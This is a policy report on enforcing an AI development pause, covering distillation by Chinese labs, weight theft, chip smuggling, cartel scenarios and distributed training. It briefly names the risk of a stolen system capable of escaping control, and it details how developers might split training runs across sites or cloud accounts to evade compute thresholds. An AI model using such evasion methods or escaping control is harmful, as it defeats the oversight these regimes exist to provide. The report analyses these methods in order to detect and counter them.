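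In July Kratsios accused Moonshot of targeting Anthropic's Fable model. On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. It named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and said the Chinese government probably knew about it. The agencies went further than Anthropic had, calling distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development rather than a supplement to it.

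Beijing rejected this the next day. A foreign ministry spokesperson attributed China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

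The charge of a double standard is partly fair. Lambert notes in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models owe much to distillation from Chinese open-weight models, and that American companies have rarely enforced their terms against distillation. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) adds that the makers of Cursor, an American coding tool, built a new model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and admitted it only after developers found out. But Moonshot had published K2.5 for others to use, whereas Anthropic had tried to keep the Chinese companies from using its models.

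American law gives the companies limited protection. Distillation of this kind breaches their terms of service, but LawAI thinks a claim for theft of trade secrets is very unlikely to succeed under current law.

### Is copying the core of Chinese development?

The agencies' case for calling distillation the core has a problem with dates. They say DeepSeek distilled 12 American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train V3 and R1, but at least eight of the 12 came out after R1's release in January 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet appeared in February 2025 and Grok 4 in July. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, released in August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September, came out after even the period the agencies give.

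Loose wording is the most likely explanation. DeepSeek kept releasing updated models under the R1 and V3 names during 2025, and the agencies may have meant those. According to Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI's February memo was about training R1's successor. But the agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. That figure is for the original V3, which could have learned only from the few older models on the list, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

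There is similar doubt about Kimi K3. The agencies wrote that Moonshot trained it on significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5. But Fable 5 was released to the public only weeks before Moonshot announced K3, and Lambert thinks that was too late for it to have had any effect. Moonshot could have added the data late, since Anthropic saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of release. But Moonshot would then have had little time for the long work that follows fine-tuning.

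The amount of copying doesn't match the results very well either. Lambert estimated that the Moonshot and MiniMax exchanges came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens (words or fragments of words), enough to improve a model noticeably, compared with 20 billion in Olmo 3's whole fine-tuning set. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges, less than 1 percent of the total, would have had a negligible effect. Yet DeepSeek has repeatedly ranked near the top of Chinese developers, while MiniMax, which had by far the most exchanges, has not. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic could count only the traffic it detected on Claude.

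CNAS infers that distillation is important from the effort companies put into it. They are well funded and compete fiercely, so CNAS says this effort would be a "remarkable strategic error" if it weren't helping them. CNAS also takes the small size of China's industry for expert-written training data as a sign that Chinese developers depend on distillation. The companies' effort does suggest that distillation is worthwhile, but it doesn't show that it is essential. The Zyphra developer observes that copying is far cheaper than hiring experts to write out solutions, as American companies do, and that China has plenty of experts to hire if it must.

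Public data can't settle how much distillation contributes to Chinese models. As CNAS explains, a proper test would train the same model twice, with and without the distilled answers, which would require the Chinese developers' private data and hundreds of millions of dollars. The available evidence suggests that distillation is a useful supplement to these developers' own work, not the core of their progress. Helen Toner, who heads a security research center at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, similarly told senators that distillation was unlikely to be even the main reason Chinese companies follow so closely (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*).

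### Stealing the weights

Distillation lets a developer skip some steps of training, while stealing the weights lets it skip nearly all of them. Toner estimates that theft saves months of research and tens or hundreds of millions of dollars in training costs, and removes the need for a world-class team. A leading model's weights probably take up several terabytes, which makes them awkward but not impossible to smuggle out.

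A developer that stole a leading model's weights could strip out its safeguards or train it further. The stolen model would also be far more useful for training other models than one behind a paid service, because the developer could see its hidden reasoning and full output probabilities, and no company could cut off access. Running it at scale would still take a lot of chips, and the developer couldn't learn how to build the next model from the weights alone.

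The greatest danger for a consolidation regime is the theft of a system already capable enough to escape control. A thief could make a critical attempt just by running it, without help from the people who understood its faults.

The thefts Toner lists took things other than model weights. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messages and learned details of how it developed its technology. Such secrets may be short enough to state in a sentence, and researchers take them with them when they change jobs. In January 2026 an American court convicted Linwei Ding of stealing confidential files from Google in 2022 and 2023, many of them about its AI chips. In April hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers. That is roughly the size of a large model, so the volume of data alone doesn't stop thieves. No theft of a leading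 model's weights is known, but this is only mildly reassuring, since a state that had them would want to keep it secret.

Toner cites a 2024 study by the research organization RAND, *Securing AI Model Weights*, which describes five levels of security. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 3 should stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders, and level 5 should withstand the most capable states even when they make the theft a top priority. RAND found that companies could improve in many areas immediately but would need significant long-term investment to resist the more sophisticated attackers.

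Outsiders can't easily tell how much the companies have improved their security since then. CNAS wrote in June 2026 that American companies had invested heavily in protecting their weights, through cybersecurity and programs to catch disloyal staff. Toner told the Senate in April that they remained vulnerable to both intruders and insiders. Both can be true, because defenses that would stop most criminals may fail against a determined state. A regime whose main rival is China therefore needs the highest level of security.

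### What a single closed project would change

A project that sold no access to its models would end distillation through public access. Leading companies have little reason to do this on their own, because their business is selling access. Detecting copiers is only a partial substitute, since stricter checks also block honest customers and banned users return through other accounts.

Estimates differ on how much this would slow Chinese developers. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent companies most, because large ones such as ByteDance and Xiaomi have valuable data of their own. If CNAS is right that China's data industry is weak, the setback would last longer. Either way, Chinese companies could keep distilling models that are already public, as well as one another's models.

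But secrecy would limit who benefits from the project's models. Forethought, which worries about how much power one project would hold, suggests letting many companies adapt the models and sell access to them. That would spread the benefits, but it would also give outside developers another chance to copy the models. The government would have to choose between sharing its best models widely and keeping them from outside developers.

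It is less clear whether one project would be harder to steal from than several. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and could draw on the government's best protection. But Forethought notes that some weaknesses grow with the number of employees and buildings, and one very large project might have more of both than several smaller ones combined. It would also attract stronger attacks, perhaps before its defenses were ready. The government could instead impose strict security on several companies and get part of the security benefit without merging them.

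Forethought thinks a single project's weights would be harder to steal, but that China would try harder to get them. It therefore expects centralization to do more to keep weights from weaker groups than from China. That would help against illicit developers, who lack the skill to break into a well-guarded project. But a successful theft by China could do more damage than it would today, because a merged project would have everyone's best methods in one place.

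Copied models sometimes outperform the originals. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus, thanks largely to distillation from unreleased versions of Opus. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) disputes the White House's claim that distilled copies fall short of the original, citing the cybersecurity skills of Z.ai's GLM 5.1. Reinforcement learning makes this possible because a model that starts from another model's answers can then improve through its own attempts.

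Overtaking the leader in every area is harder. Epoch AI argues that a developer with less computing power could do so only by finding better methods faster than its richer rivals, and it sees no reason to expect this. While the leader keeps releasing better models, a copier also loses time on every generation, because it has to wait for the new model, collect answers from it and then train for perhaps three months. If the leader stopped, a copier could catch up with the last model it had access to and then surpass it, at a pace that depends on its own chips and researchers.

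## What could private developers build in breach of the rules?

An illicit developer needs a starting model, money, chips and skilled people. Open-weight models are free to start from, and about $100 million would buy roughly as many smuggled chips as DeepSeek used to train V3. With that budget, a group could modify a strong open-weight model, or perhaps train a decent one from scratch. Surpassing the frontier would take far more chips and some of the world's scarcest researchers.

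### Models that nobody can recall

The best open-weight models trail the closed frontier by only about half a year. A regime could forbid new releases but couldn't recall the models people have already downloaded. A downloaded model is a complete copy that runs without contacting its developer, so the developer can't switch it off and doesn't know who has it. Even if public websites delete their copies, anyone with a private one can still pass it on.

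The download saves a lot of computing. Sixteen H100s, the most that anyone could own without monitoring under the MIRI draft treaty, would need about eight years to repeat the training of Kimi K2 Thinking. The download saves even more research. Epoch AI estimated that only about a tenth of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024 went on the final training of released models. The rest paid for experiments and other research. A follower who already knows what works can skip most of that research.

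The treaty would cap further training of old models at 10^23 FLOP. Sixteen H100s could reach that cap in about ten weeks, and nobody would be monitoring them if they continued past it. Memory is a tighter constraint. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would fill 1.4 terabytes even if compressed to half a byte each, and sixteen H100s have only 1.28 terabytes of fast memory. H200s would help, because they have more memory and the treaty would count them the same as H100s. But training takes more memory than running a model, so a group that stayed within the chip limit would probably start from a smaller model.

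An illicit developer who starts with an old open model, even a good one, starts behind where the frontier was when the regime began. Fine-tuning can make the model dangerous by removing its safeguards or improving its hacking skills. But a critical attempt would require capabilities that nobody had published, so the group would have to develop them itself.

### The price of a frontier model and the price of a modified one

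Estimates of what it costs to train a frontier model in 2026 differ several-fold. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) puts one run at about $1.5 billion. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg uses Epoch AI's data to July 2026 and finds that the most expensive run so far cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The lower figure covers energy and only the part of the chips' working life that the run used up.

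An illicit developer would struggle to rent chips or share them with lawful projects, which would make them harder to pay for. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) puts the purchase price of a frontier cluster of 100,000 chips at $3 to $5 billion. Such a cluster also needs 130 to 180 megawatts of electricity, which would be very hard to hide from the local police. A frontier developer's spending also goes beyond one cluster. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

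Modifying an existing model is far cheaper than training a new one. *Memory Scarcity* estimates that reinforcement learning and distillation can bring an open-weight model up to the level of the previous frontier for tens of millions of dollars, a few percent of the cost of the paper's $1.5 billion run. It projects that this cost will fall toward single-digit millions by 2030. These figures come from a scenario model, not the accounts of real projects, but narrower changes, such as Kimi-Dev's extra training in software repair, clearly cost less.

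A ban would raise these costs by pushing buyers onto the black market, where Nvidia hardware already sells for 1.5 to 2 times the normal price. It would also cut illicit developers off from investors and ordinary customers, who pay for most frontier work today. A criminal group would need to fund the project from its other business or from crimes committed with the model.

### How many chips smugglers move

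Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 percent of the world's.

Epoch AI reached its estimate in two ways. For the diversion estimate, it added up the chips that prosecutors or journalists had described as diverted or missing, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted these for false reports and for chips that never reached China, then scaled up the result to account for undetected smuggling. It guessed that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allowed for anything from 10 to 80 percent. The median estimate was 530,000 H100-equivalents.

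For the resale estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of vendors in China (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (about 200 to 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The result was 700,000. The final figure combines the resale and diversion estimates, with more weight on diversion.

The unknown detection rate accounts for much of the wide range, but the count of reported chips is also uncertain. Nearly 90 percent of it comes from two cases, one involving the American server maker Super Micro and the other the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed. Epoch AI treated the cases as separate in April 2026, but prosecutors linked them in December, so the count may include some servers twice.

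CNAS (2025) earlier estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, close to Epoch AI's 169,000 for that year. Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from CNAS, so the similarity is weaker evidence than two independent estimates would be. Customs records provide a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. Smuggling would explain the gap, though Epoch AI says only that the data are consistent with it.

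### The prosecutions and the buyers

*Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) compares four American cases that together involve about $974 million in chips, servers and payments.

| Case | Charges announced | Hardware | Alleged method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor, Florida | November 2025 | 400 A100s; agents stopped 50 H200s | A supposed real estate firm shipped through Malaysia and Thailand |
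| Hao Global, Texas | December 2025 | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s, including failed exports | False labels such as "adapter modules" |
| Super Micro | March 2026 | $2.5 billion of servers, at least $510 million of which went on to China | A go-between in Southeast Asia, and dummy servers to fool inspectors |
| Earthmade Computer, California | October 2026 | $300 million of servers | Shipment through Kuala Lumpur |

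Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. A Super Micro contractor pleaded guilty to four counts a year later, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Super Micro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, is awaiting trial.

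On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added a Chinese businessman, Shuwei Shao, to the Super Micro case. He allegedly paid for servers on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers, some of them with ties to the Chinese military (Oreskovic, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*, 2026). *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that one of his companies develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems. Shao is a fugitive, and no court has tested the charges yet.

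The other known buyers look more ordinary, and none resembles a drug gang. Prosecutors in the Texas investigation say that staff of a Chinese AI company took part in the conspiracy. One broker described a $120 million order for a maker of electrical appliances. The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, draws on procurement contracts that point to Chinese universities and research institutions as buyers.

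Nearly all of this trade supplies organizations that are lawful where they operate. Selling the chips breaks American law but not Chinese law, so dozens of vendors in China have advertised them openly. Their customers can install the chips in a normal data center, hire technicians and pay the electricity bill without hiding anything. The smuggling record is much better evidence of how rival companies get around export controls than of what criminal groups could do, because an illicit developer would also have to hide the chips for as long as it used them.

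Getting the chips may be the easier part. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that diversion was hard to control because it probably happened several sales down the chain. Inside the United States, a group might not need smugglers if it could buy chips through a company with a plausible lawful purpose.

The effect of a ban depends on whether China joins it. An American regime alone would leave the Chinese market legal and encourage it to grow. A treaty that included China would make the trade illegal in both countries and force vendors to sell in secret. Even then, a researcher at MIRI guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring worldwide, though the number should shrink as chips wear out. Just 10,000 could perform 10^26 FLOP in about four months, but one group would have to acquire them all and make them work together.

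### Could a drug cartel do it?

The MIRI researcher's post argued that a lack of political will was a bigger obstacle to policing a ban than physical difficulty. A commenter asked in reply how anyone would stop a Latin American drug cartel from building a superintelligence. The commenter argued that cartels have plenty of money, take an interest in unusual technology and are hard to destroy, and that a ban would leave idle chips and many researchers willing to defect. A cartel might also see a chance for a decisive advantage once everyone else had stopped.

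The MIRI researcher called this a good case study but disagreed about the chips. The treaty would let people run today's models on monitored hardware, so chips would stay valuable for legal uses and their owners would have reason to hold on to them. Governments would crack down on smuggling, much as they try to keep the materials for weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. Few people have the know-how, and they would face pressure from their peers and the police.

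Under the rules in a follow-up post from MIRI, helping with banned research would be a crime for citizens of member states, and moving abroad would not protect them from arrest. Governments would also pay former AI developers to do safer research, which would make them more expensive for anyone else to hire.

A large cartel could plausibly raise $103 million, which is what one Chinese trader in Epoch AI's records charged for about 2,000 chips. That many H100s could perform 10^25 FLOP, about what DeepSeek V4 took to train, in roughly two months. They would draw around three megawatts, which might pass for a factory's demand. A frontier cluster has fifty times as many chips, so it would stretch even a rich cartel's budget and be much harder to hide.

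MIRI's confidence about denying chips to cartels is also better justified for large clusters than for small ones. Hao Global was a shell company with almost no assets, yet 1,776 of its chips are thought to have reached China, nearly as many as DeepSeek used for V3. A cartel would face more difficulty than Hao Global's customers because it would also have to hide the chips from governments at the destination, but cartels have long experience of hiding things from governments.

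MIRI's best argument, at least for frontier work, is that know-how is scarce. The leading companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, and MIRI cites a common belief that only hundreds are critical. The commenter offers no evidence that many would join a cartel. If one in a hundred of the 5,000 did, the cartel would have fifty experienced people, probably enough to modify an open model well. But fifty people with 2,000 chips probably could not overtake companies that had thousands of researchers and far more hardware when they stopped.

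Private developers might not have to move quickly. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the training compute needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. If that continued for five years, a model that once took 10^26 FLOP to train would take about 4 × 10^23, and sixteen H100s could train it in ten months. The MIRI researcher's gut estimate is that progress would slow to about a third of its current rate if the top 500 researchers stopped work. The same reduction would then take 15 years.

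Taking away chips would not be enough to slow research that much. MIRI cites a study in which about two thirds of recent AI innovations needed less computing power than 16 H100s provide. The treaty therefore depends heavily on stopping the researchers themselves, which gets harder once AI can do their work. MIRI concedes that widely available models capable of AI research would hurt its plan. By late 2026 AI was doing a growing share of research at the leading companies, and if open-weight models can soon do the same, a cartel will need to recruit fewer people.

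## Can training be spread over many small sites to escape notice?

A frontier cluster is hard to hide because it puts 100,000 chips and well over 100 megawatts of power demand in one place. Distributed training could avoid this concentration by training one model on hardware at several sites. It already works over ordinary internet connections, but by the end of 2025 the largest public runs had used only about a thousandth of the computing power used to train the largest frontier models. A secret run of frontier size would need at least as many chips as a normal one, and its owner would have to keep thousands of sites secret instead of one.

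### Why chips usually sit together

Training is a long series of small steps. In each step, the model predicts a batch of text, and the chips calculate a gradient, the set of adjustments to the model's weights that would improve the prediction. When many chips share a batch, they have to combine their gradients before the next step, or their copies of the model will no longer match. A gradient contains one number per weight, so every step moves a lot of data, and data centers use high-speed cables to carry it. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek V3 this way over home connections, which typically upload 60 megabits per second, would take 5,000 years.

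Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, described a way for sites to communicate far less often. Every site starts a round with the same model and trains its own copy for many steps on its own share of the data. It then sends only the total change in its weights. The shared model moves by the average of these changes, and every site receives the result and starts the next round from it. In its simplest form, the update rule is

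new θ = θ − α × (1/k) × Σ (θ − θᵢ)

where θ is the shared model's weights at the start of the round, θᵢ is site i's weights at the end of it, k is the number of sites and α sets how far to move. If α is 1, the new model is simply the average of the sites' models. DiLoCo also adds momentum, which means that part of each round's movement carries over into the next.

In the main experiment, eight sites trained a model with 150 million weights and communicated once every 500 steps. The resulting model predicted text slightly better than one trained the usual way on the same amount of data, and its training used a five-hundredth of the traffic. But the largest model in the study had only 400 million weights. Later experiments found that quality falls as the number of sites grows. By Epoch AI's reading, going from one site to eight lowers quality as much as losing a third of the computing power.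 If that trend continued to 10,000 sites, a developer would need six times as much computing power as at one site to get an equally good model.

Covenant-72B, a 2026 model with 72 billion weights, shows how much traffic these methods save. At two bytes per weight, one full set of changes is 144 gigabytes, which takes about 19 minutes to send over a one-gigabit-per-second line. Each training step took about 40 seconds, so if the sites had sent changes after every step, as in ordinary training, the chips would have sat idle nearly all the time. Covenant's sites communicated once every 30 steps, which would still have meant a 19-minute wait after every 20 minutes of work. Compressing the data by a factor of 146 reduces the wait to about eight seconds.

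In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) reach the ratio of 146 by having each site send only the 64 largest of every 4,096 numbers, using two bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. The site keeps what it did not send and adds that to later updates, so the small changes still count eventually. The ratio assumes four bytes for each original number, so the real updates were nearly two gigabytes, about twice the size in the example. Each site also had to download the other sites' updates. In practice the pauses averaged 70 seconds, and the chips spent about 94 percent of their time training.

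### What the public runs have achieved

The table compares three distributed runs with two models trained in ordinary data centers. The compute figures follow the usual rule of six operations per weight for each token of training text. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing scores about 25 percent.

| Model | Weights | Training tokens | FLOP | Participants | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
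| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14 approved sites | 32.7% |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved sites only | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | At least 70 in all, up to 20 at a time | 67.1% |
| LLM360 K2 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10^23 | One data center operator | 65.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | Meta | 65.6% |

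Covenant-72B is the first of the three distributed models to perform about as well as centrally trained models of its size. It matched Llama 2 70B on the exam with a little over half the computing power, though it did worse at choosing sensible endings for everyday passages (80.6 percent against 84.3). Lidin and colleagues attribute the difference to data and training recipes. They may be right, but the same factors may also have raised Covenant-72B's exam score. Developers have learned a lot about data since Llama 2 came out in 2023, so matching it doesn't prove that distributed training produces models as good as those trained centrally.

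Covenant-72B compares much less well with current models. Its chat version solved 26 percent of a set of competition mathematics problems, while the smallest model DeepSeek distilled from R1, with 1.5 billion weights, solved 84 percent of a similar set. Covenant's final training left out reasoning examples, so some of the gap is unrelated to the number of sites.

Anyone could join the Covenant run, and a program accepted each contribution only if it improved the model. But joining took at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which rent for about $50 an hour according to Cruz in *Orion-100B*, so home computers could not take part. This limitation is common because most methods of this kind require every site to train the entire model, as Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs*. The site with the least memory therefore limits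 the size of the model.

Some developers avoid this by splitting the model between sites. In 2026 the company Macrocosmos divided the 100 billion weights of its model Orion-100B among single chips in five American data centers. The 48 chips ran at about 65 percent of the speed they would have reached in one place. Macrocosmos stopped after two days because of the cost, when the model had been trained on a thousandth as much text as Covenant-72B. The experiment is good evidence that the method is fast enough to use, but it gives almost no evidence of how good a finished model would be.

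Reinforcement learning suits scattered sites better, because most of the work is generating attempts at problems, which each site can do with little contact with the others. Prime Intellect, the startup behind INTELLECT-1, used more than 800 machines this way to train INTELLECT-2 from an existing open model with 32 billion weights. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) notes that INTELLECT-2 seems to have been worse than the model it started from, though the cause may be flaws in the training method rather than the distance between machines. The company trained its next model, INTELLECT-3, in one place. An illicit developer would probably start from open weights anyway, so reinforcement learning is the most natural use of small sites.

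### How far behind the frontier

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used in the largest distributed training runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both trends continued, distributed runs would catch up around mid-2031. Epoch AI doubts they will, because someone would have to supply the chips.

Epoch AI uses earlier networks to gauge how large distributed training could become. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, was once faster than the world's top 500 supercomputers combined. A network of that speed could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. The Bitcoin network consists of about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI would pay for a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI concludes from these comparisons that today's distributed networks could become 30 to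 3,000 times larger, but probably won't reach the frontier this decade.

That is reassuring for a regime whose rules apply only near the frontier, such as Biden's reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP. It is less reassuring for the MIRI draft treaty, which would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Covenant-72B used almost half that. One more year of 20-fold growth would take distributed runs to about 10^25 FLOP, roughly what DeepSeek V4 needed. Enforcers of a treaty with a low limit therefore can't rely for long on distributed training being weak, and would have to stop the runs.

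Public runs would be easy to stop at first, because their organizers have to advertise for participants. Covenant-72B, for example, coordinated its participants through a public blockchain. The organizers of a secret run could not openly recruit strangers, so they would probably have to buy or rent most of the hardware.

### Large data centers and small sites

Kryś and colleagues distinguish between companies linking their own large data centers and many independent participants pooling their hardware. People often confuse the two. Both use some of the same methods, but they cause different problems for a regime.

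Companies that spread training over several sites do so to get enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a training run that would draw 10 gigawatts, more than any single American power plant can supply. The run would use 23 data centers, built next to gas plants with spare capacity and joined by 4,800 kilometers of fiber-optic cable. As in ordinary training, the sites would combine their gradients after every step. This would take less than a quarter of a second out of every five seconds. The network would cost about $410 million, under 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers. In 2025 Nvidia tested a similar approach on a model with 340 billion weights, using two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart.

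Spreading training across these 23 sites would not hide it, because even the smallest site would draw 300 megawatts, about twice as much as a frontier cluster of 100,000 chips. Linked data centers matter to a regime mainly because they let a rival state keep expanding its training runs when no single location has enough power. A rule that counts computing power separately for each building would also miss them, but counting the total for the whole run would easily fix that.

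Volunteer pools have small sites but no single owner, so it is less clear whom a government should hold responsible. They can also be hard to shut down. DiLoCo tolerates the loss of sites during a run, so police who seized a few might only slow the run down. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports that training continued through frequent, deliberately caused hardware failures without losing quality.

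The hardest case for a regime is one owner who secretly controls many small sites. The MIRI draft already forbids this, since it treats chips that work together over a network as one cluster. But each site on its own could be small enough to need no registration, and an inspector who found one might have no reason to suspect others. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) warns that developers might arrange their hardware this way to evade registration and monitoring, and argues that regulators must design their rules to catch them.

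### Are compute thresholds obsolete?

Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, written in late 2024, argues that computing-power thresholds were already a poor basis for regulation. Computing power keeps getting cheaper, so a fixed threshold catches more and more small companies. If the government raises the threshold to spare them, it misses newer models that can do as much with less computing power. Distributed training also makes thresholds easier to evade. If cloud companies have to identify only the customers who use more than a certain amount of computing power, developers can read the limit in the rule and keep each part of a run below it.

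Hyperdimensional also expected the technique to improve, because almost everyone in AI would benefit, including Chinese developers short of chips. It acknowledged that nobody knew how many sites a run could use or whether it could mix different kinds of hardware, and it called training on millions of home computers unlikely. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a critic named Mueller, who argues that governing AI's computing power would require total control of distributed computing, which is unrealistic. The paper warns that if distributed training keeps scaling, governments could lose the ability to physically detect frontier training runs within a decade.

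Kryś and colleagues reply that low-communication training changes where the chips can be but not how many a developer needs. Big companies can adopt any improvement too, and they have far more hardware, so they should stay ahead. Limits on chip supply, such as export controls, would still restrict what everyone else could build.

The reply is convincing about supply, but it doesn't defend rules that depend on someone noticing a large building. Even with distributed training, a threshold on the size of training runs can still reveal which well-known companies are training powerful models, because those companies have little reason to hide a run and would struggle to do so. But a ban on runs above the threshold can be enforced against people willing to break the law only to the extent that the government knows where the chips are.

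Distributed training will make some existing controls less useful. The 2022 American export rules banned chips partly based on the speed of the links between them, and some experts have proposed limits on networking equipment to hinder distributed training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes a judgment that such limits are "increasingly questionable", because large-scale training can now work with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between groups of chips. Kryś and colleagues suggest controlling the connections inside each server and the speed of chip memory, because every site still needs both to be fast.

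### Tracking the chips and limiting their memory

Under the MIRI draft, member states would locate and register most of the world's AI chips when the treaty began, so an evader would have to find unregistered ones. Registration is the most important remedy because it works however the evader arranges the hardware. But it would never be complete, because some chips would be smuggled, and MIRI guesses that at least 10,000 H100-equivalents would escape. Those chips become more dangerous if their owner doesn't have to gather them in one building.

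The draft originally required a site to register only if its chips were faster than 16 H100s. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) adds a memory limit, so a site would also have to register if its chips had more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the total for 16 H100s. This would stop an evader from gaining memory by using 16 H200s instead.

Limiting memory makes sense because a site that trains a whole model must hold all the weights, plus gradients and other working data that take up several times as much space. MIRI calculates that the new rule would nearly double the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and force the evader to use five times as many sites. These figures are rough because MIRI's simulator extrapolates from published experiments to sizes nobody has tried.

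Each site in the Covenant-72B run would have had to register under either limit, because eight B200s are faster than 16 H100s and have more memory. The sites used for INTELLECT-1 would not have had to register, but they trained a much smaller model. So the best distributed model so far has come from sites the treaty would monitor.

Splitting the model between sites, as Orion-100B did, could weaken the memory limit, since no site would have to hold the whole model. But the sites would then depend on one another and have to exchange data throughout training, not just between rounds, which ought to give investigators more traffic to find. MIRI still considers the memory limit enough to close the loophole, though its simulator allows for this kind of splitting.

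### People and money

According to MIRI, a secret frontier-scale run would need tens of thousands of small sites, and technicians would have to visit each one to set it up and maintain it. The treaty would reward and protect people who reported such work. If 1,000 technicians each had an independent one in 500 chance of reporting the operation, there would be about an 86 percent chance that at least one of them did.

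Whistleblowing is limited because a technician might not know there was anything to report. A small set of chips is legal under the treaty, and a technician servicing it could reasonably think it belonged to an ordinary business. The engineers running the training would know what the chips were really for, but there would be far fewer of them. Whistleblowing should therefore work best if the public knows what suspicious work looks like and if one report leads investigators to the other sites.

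Financial records could provide that link. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, chips for 10,000 sites of that size would cost $5 billion. The owner would also have to pay for rent, electricity and an internet connection at each site. An evader could use many shell companies but would still have to fund them. Rahman recommends forensic accounting, among other countermeasures, and it seems especially promising against private groups, which can't hide the spending in a national budget.

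MIRI concludes that these measures, together with inspections, make it "highly unlikely" that anyone could keep such an operation secret. MIRI is defending its own treaty, and nobody has tested the measures, but the conclusion seems sound for frontier-sized runs by private groups. It is weaker for smaller runs, which need fewer sites and people, and for states, which have more ways to keep their employees quiet.

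### What cloud providers could detect

An evader might rent chips instead of buying them. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) studies customers who split a training run among several cloud accounts or companies to stay below a reporting threshold. The term "structuring" comes from banking, where criminals split large deposits into small ones for the same reason.

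Their method relies on information that cloud providers mostly collect already. For each job, the provider checks the total arithmetic, its speed and the bandwidth between machines. If all three are high, it labels the job as training, and if only one or two are high, as possible training. It then adds up the arithmetic in all such jobs by the same customer, whether they ran one after another or at the same time while exchanging data. If the total crosses the legal threshold, someone investigates.

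The limits for single jobs have to be well below the legal threshold, or the parts of a divided run would go unnoticed. With a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest looking at jobs from 10^24 upward, and they accept that this will flag some innocent customers. A customer can disguise a job by adding misleading activity, but can't remove the arithmetic that training requires, so the job would still exceed the limits. Seferis and Fist would count the method as a success even if secret training remained possible, as long as it stretched a run to three years or more, by which time the frontier should have advanced.

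This assumes that providers know who their customers are and share their records with one another or with a regulator. Without shared records, a customer could use several providers and look small to each. Fewer than ten companies could host frontier training, which helps, but they operate under different governments. Kryś and colleagues warned in 2025 that work on customer checks and monitoring was moving too slowly.

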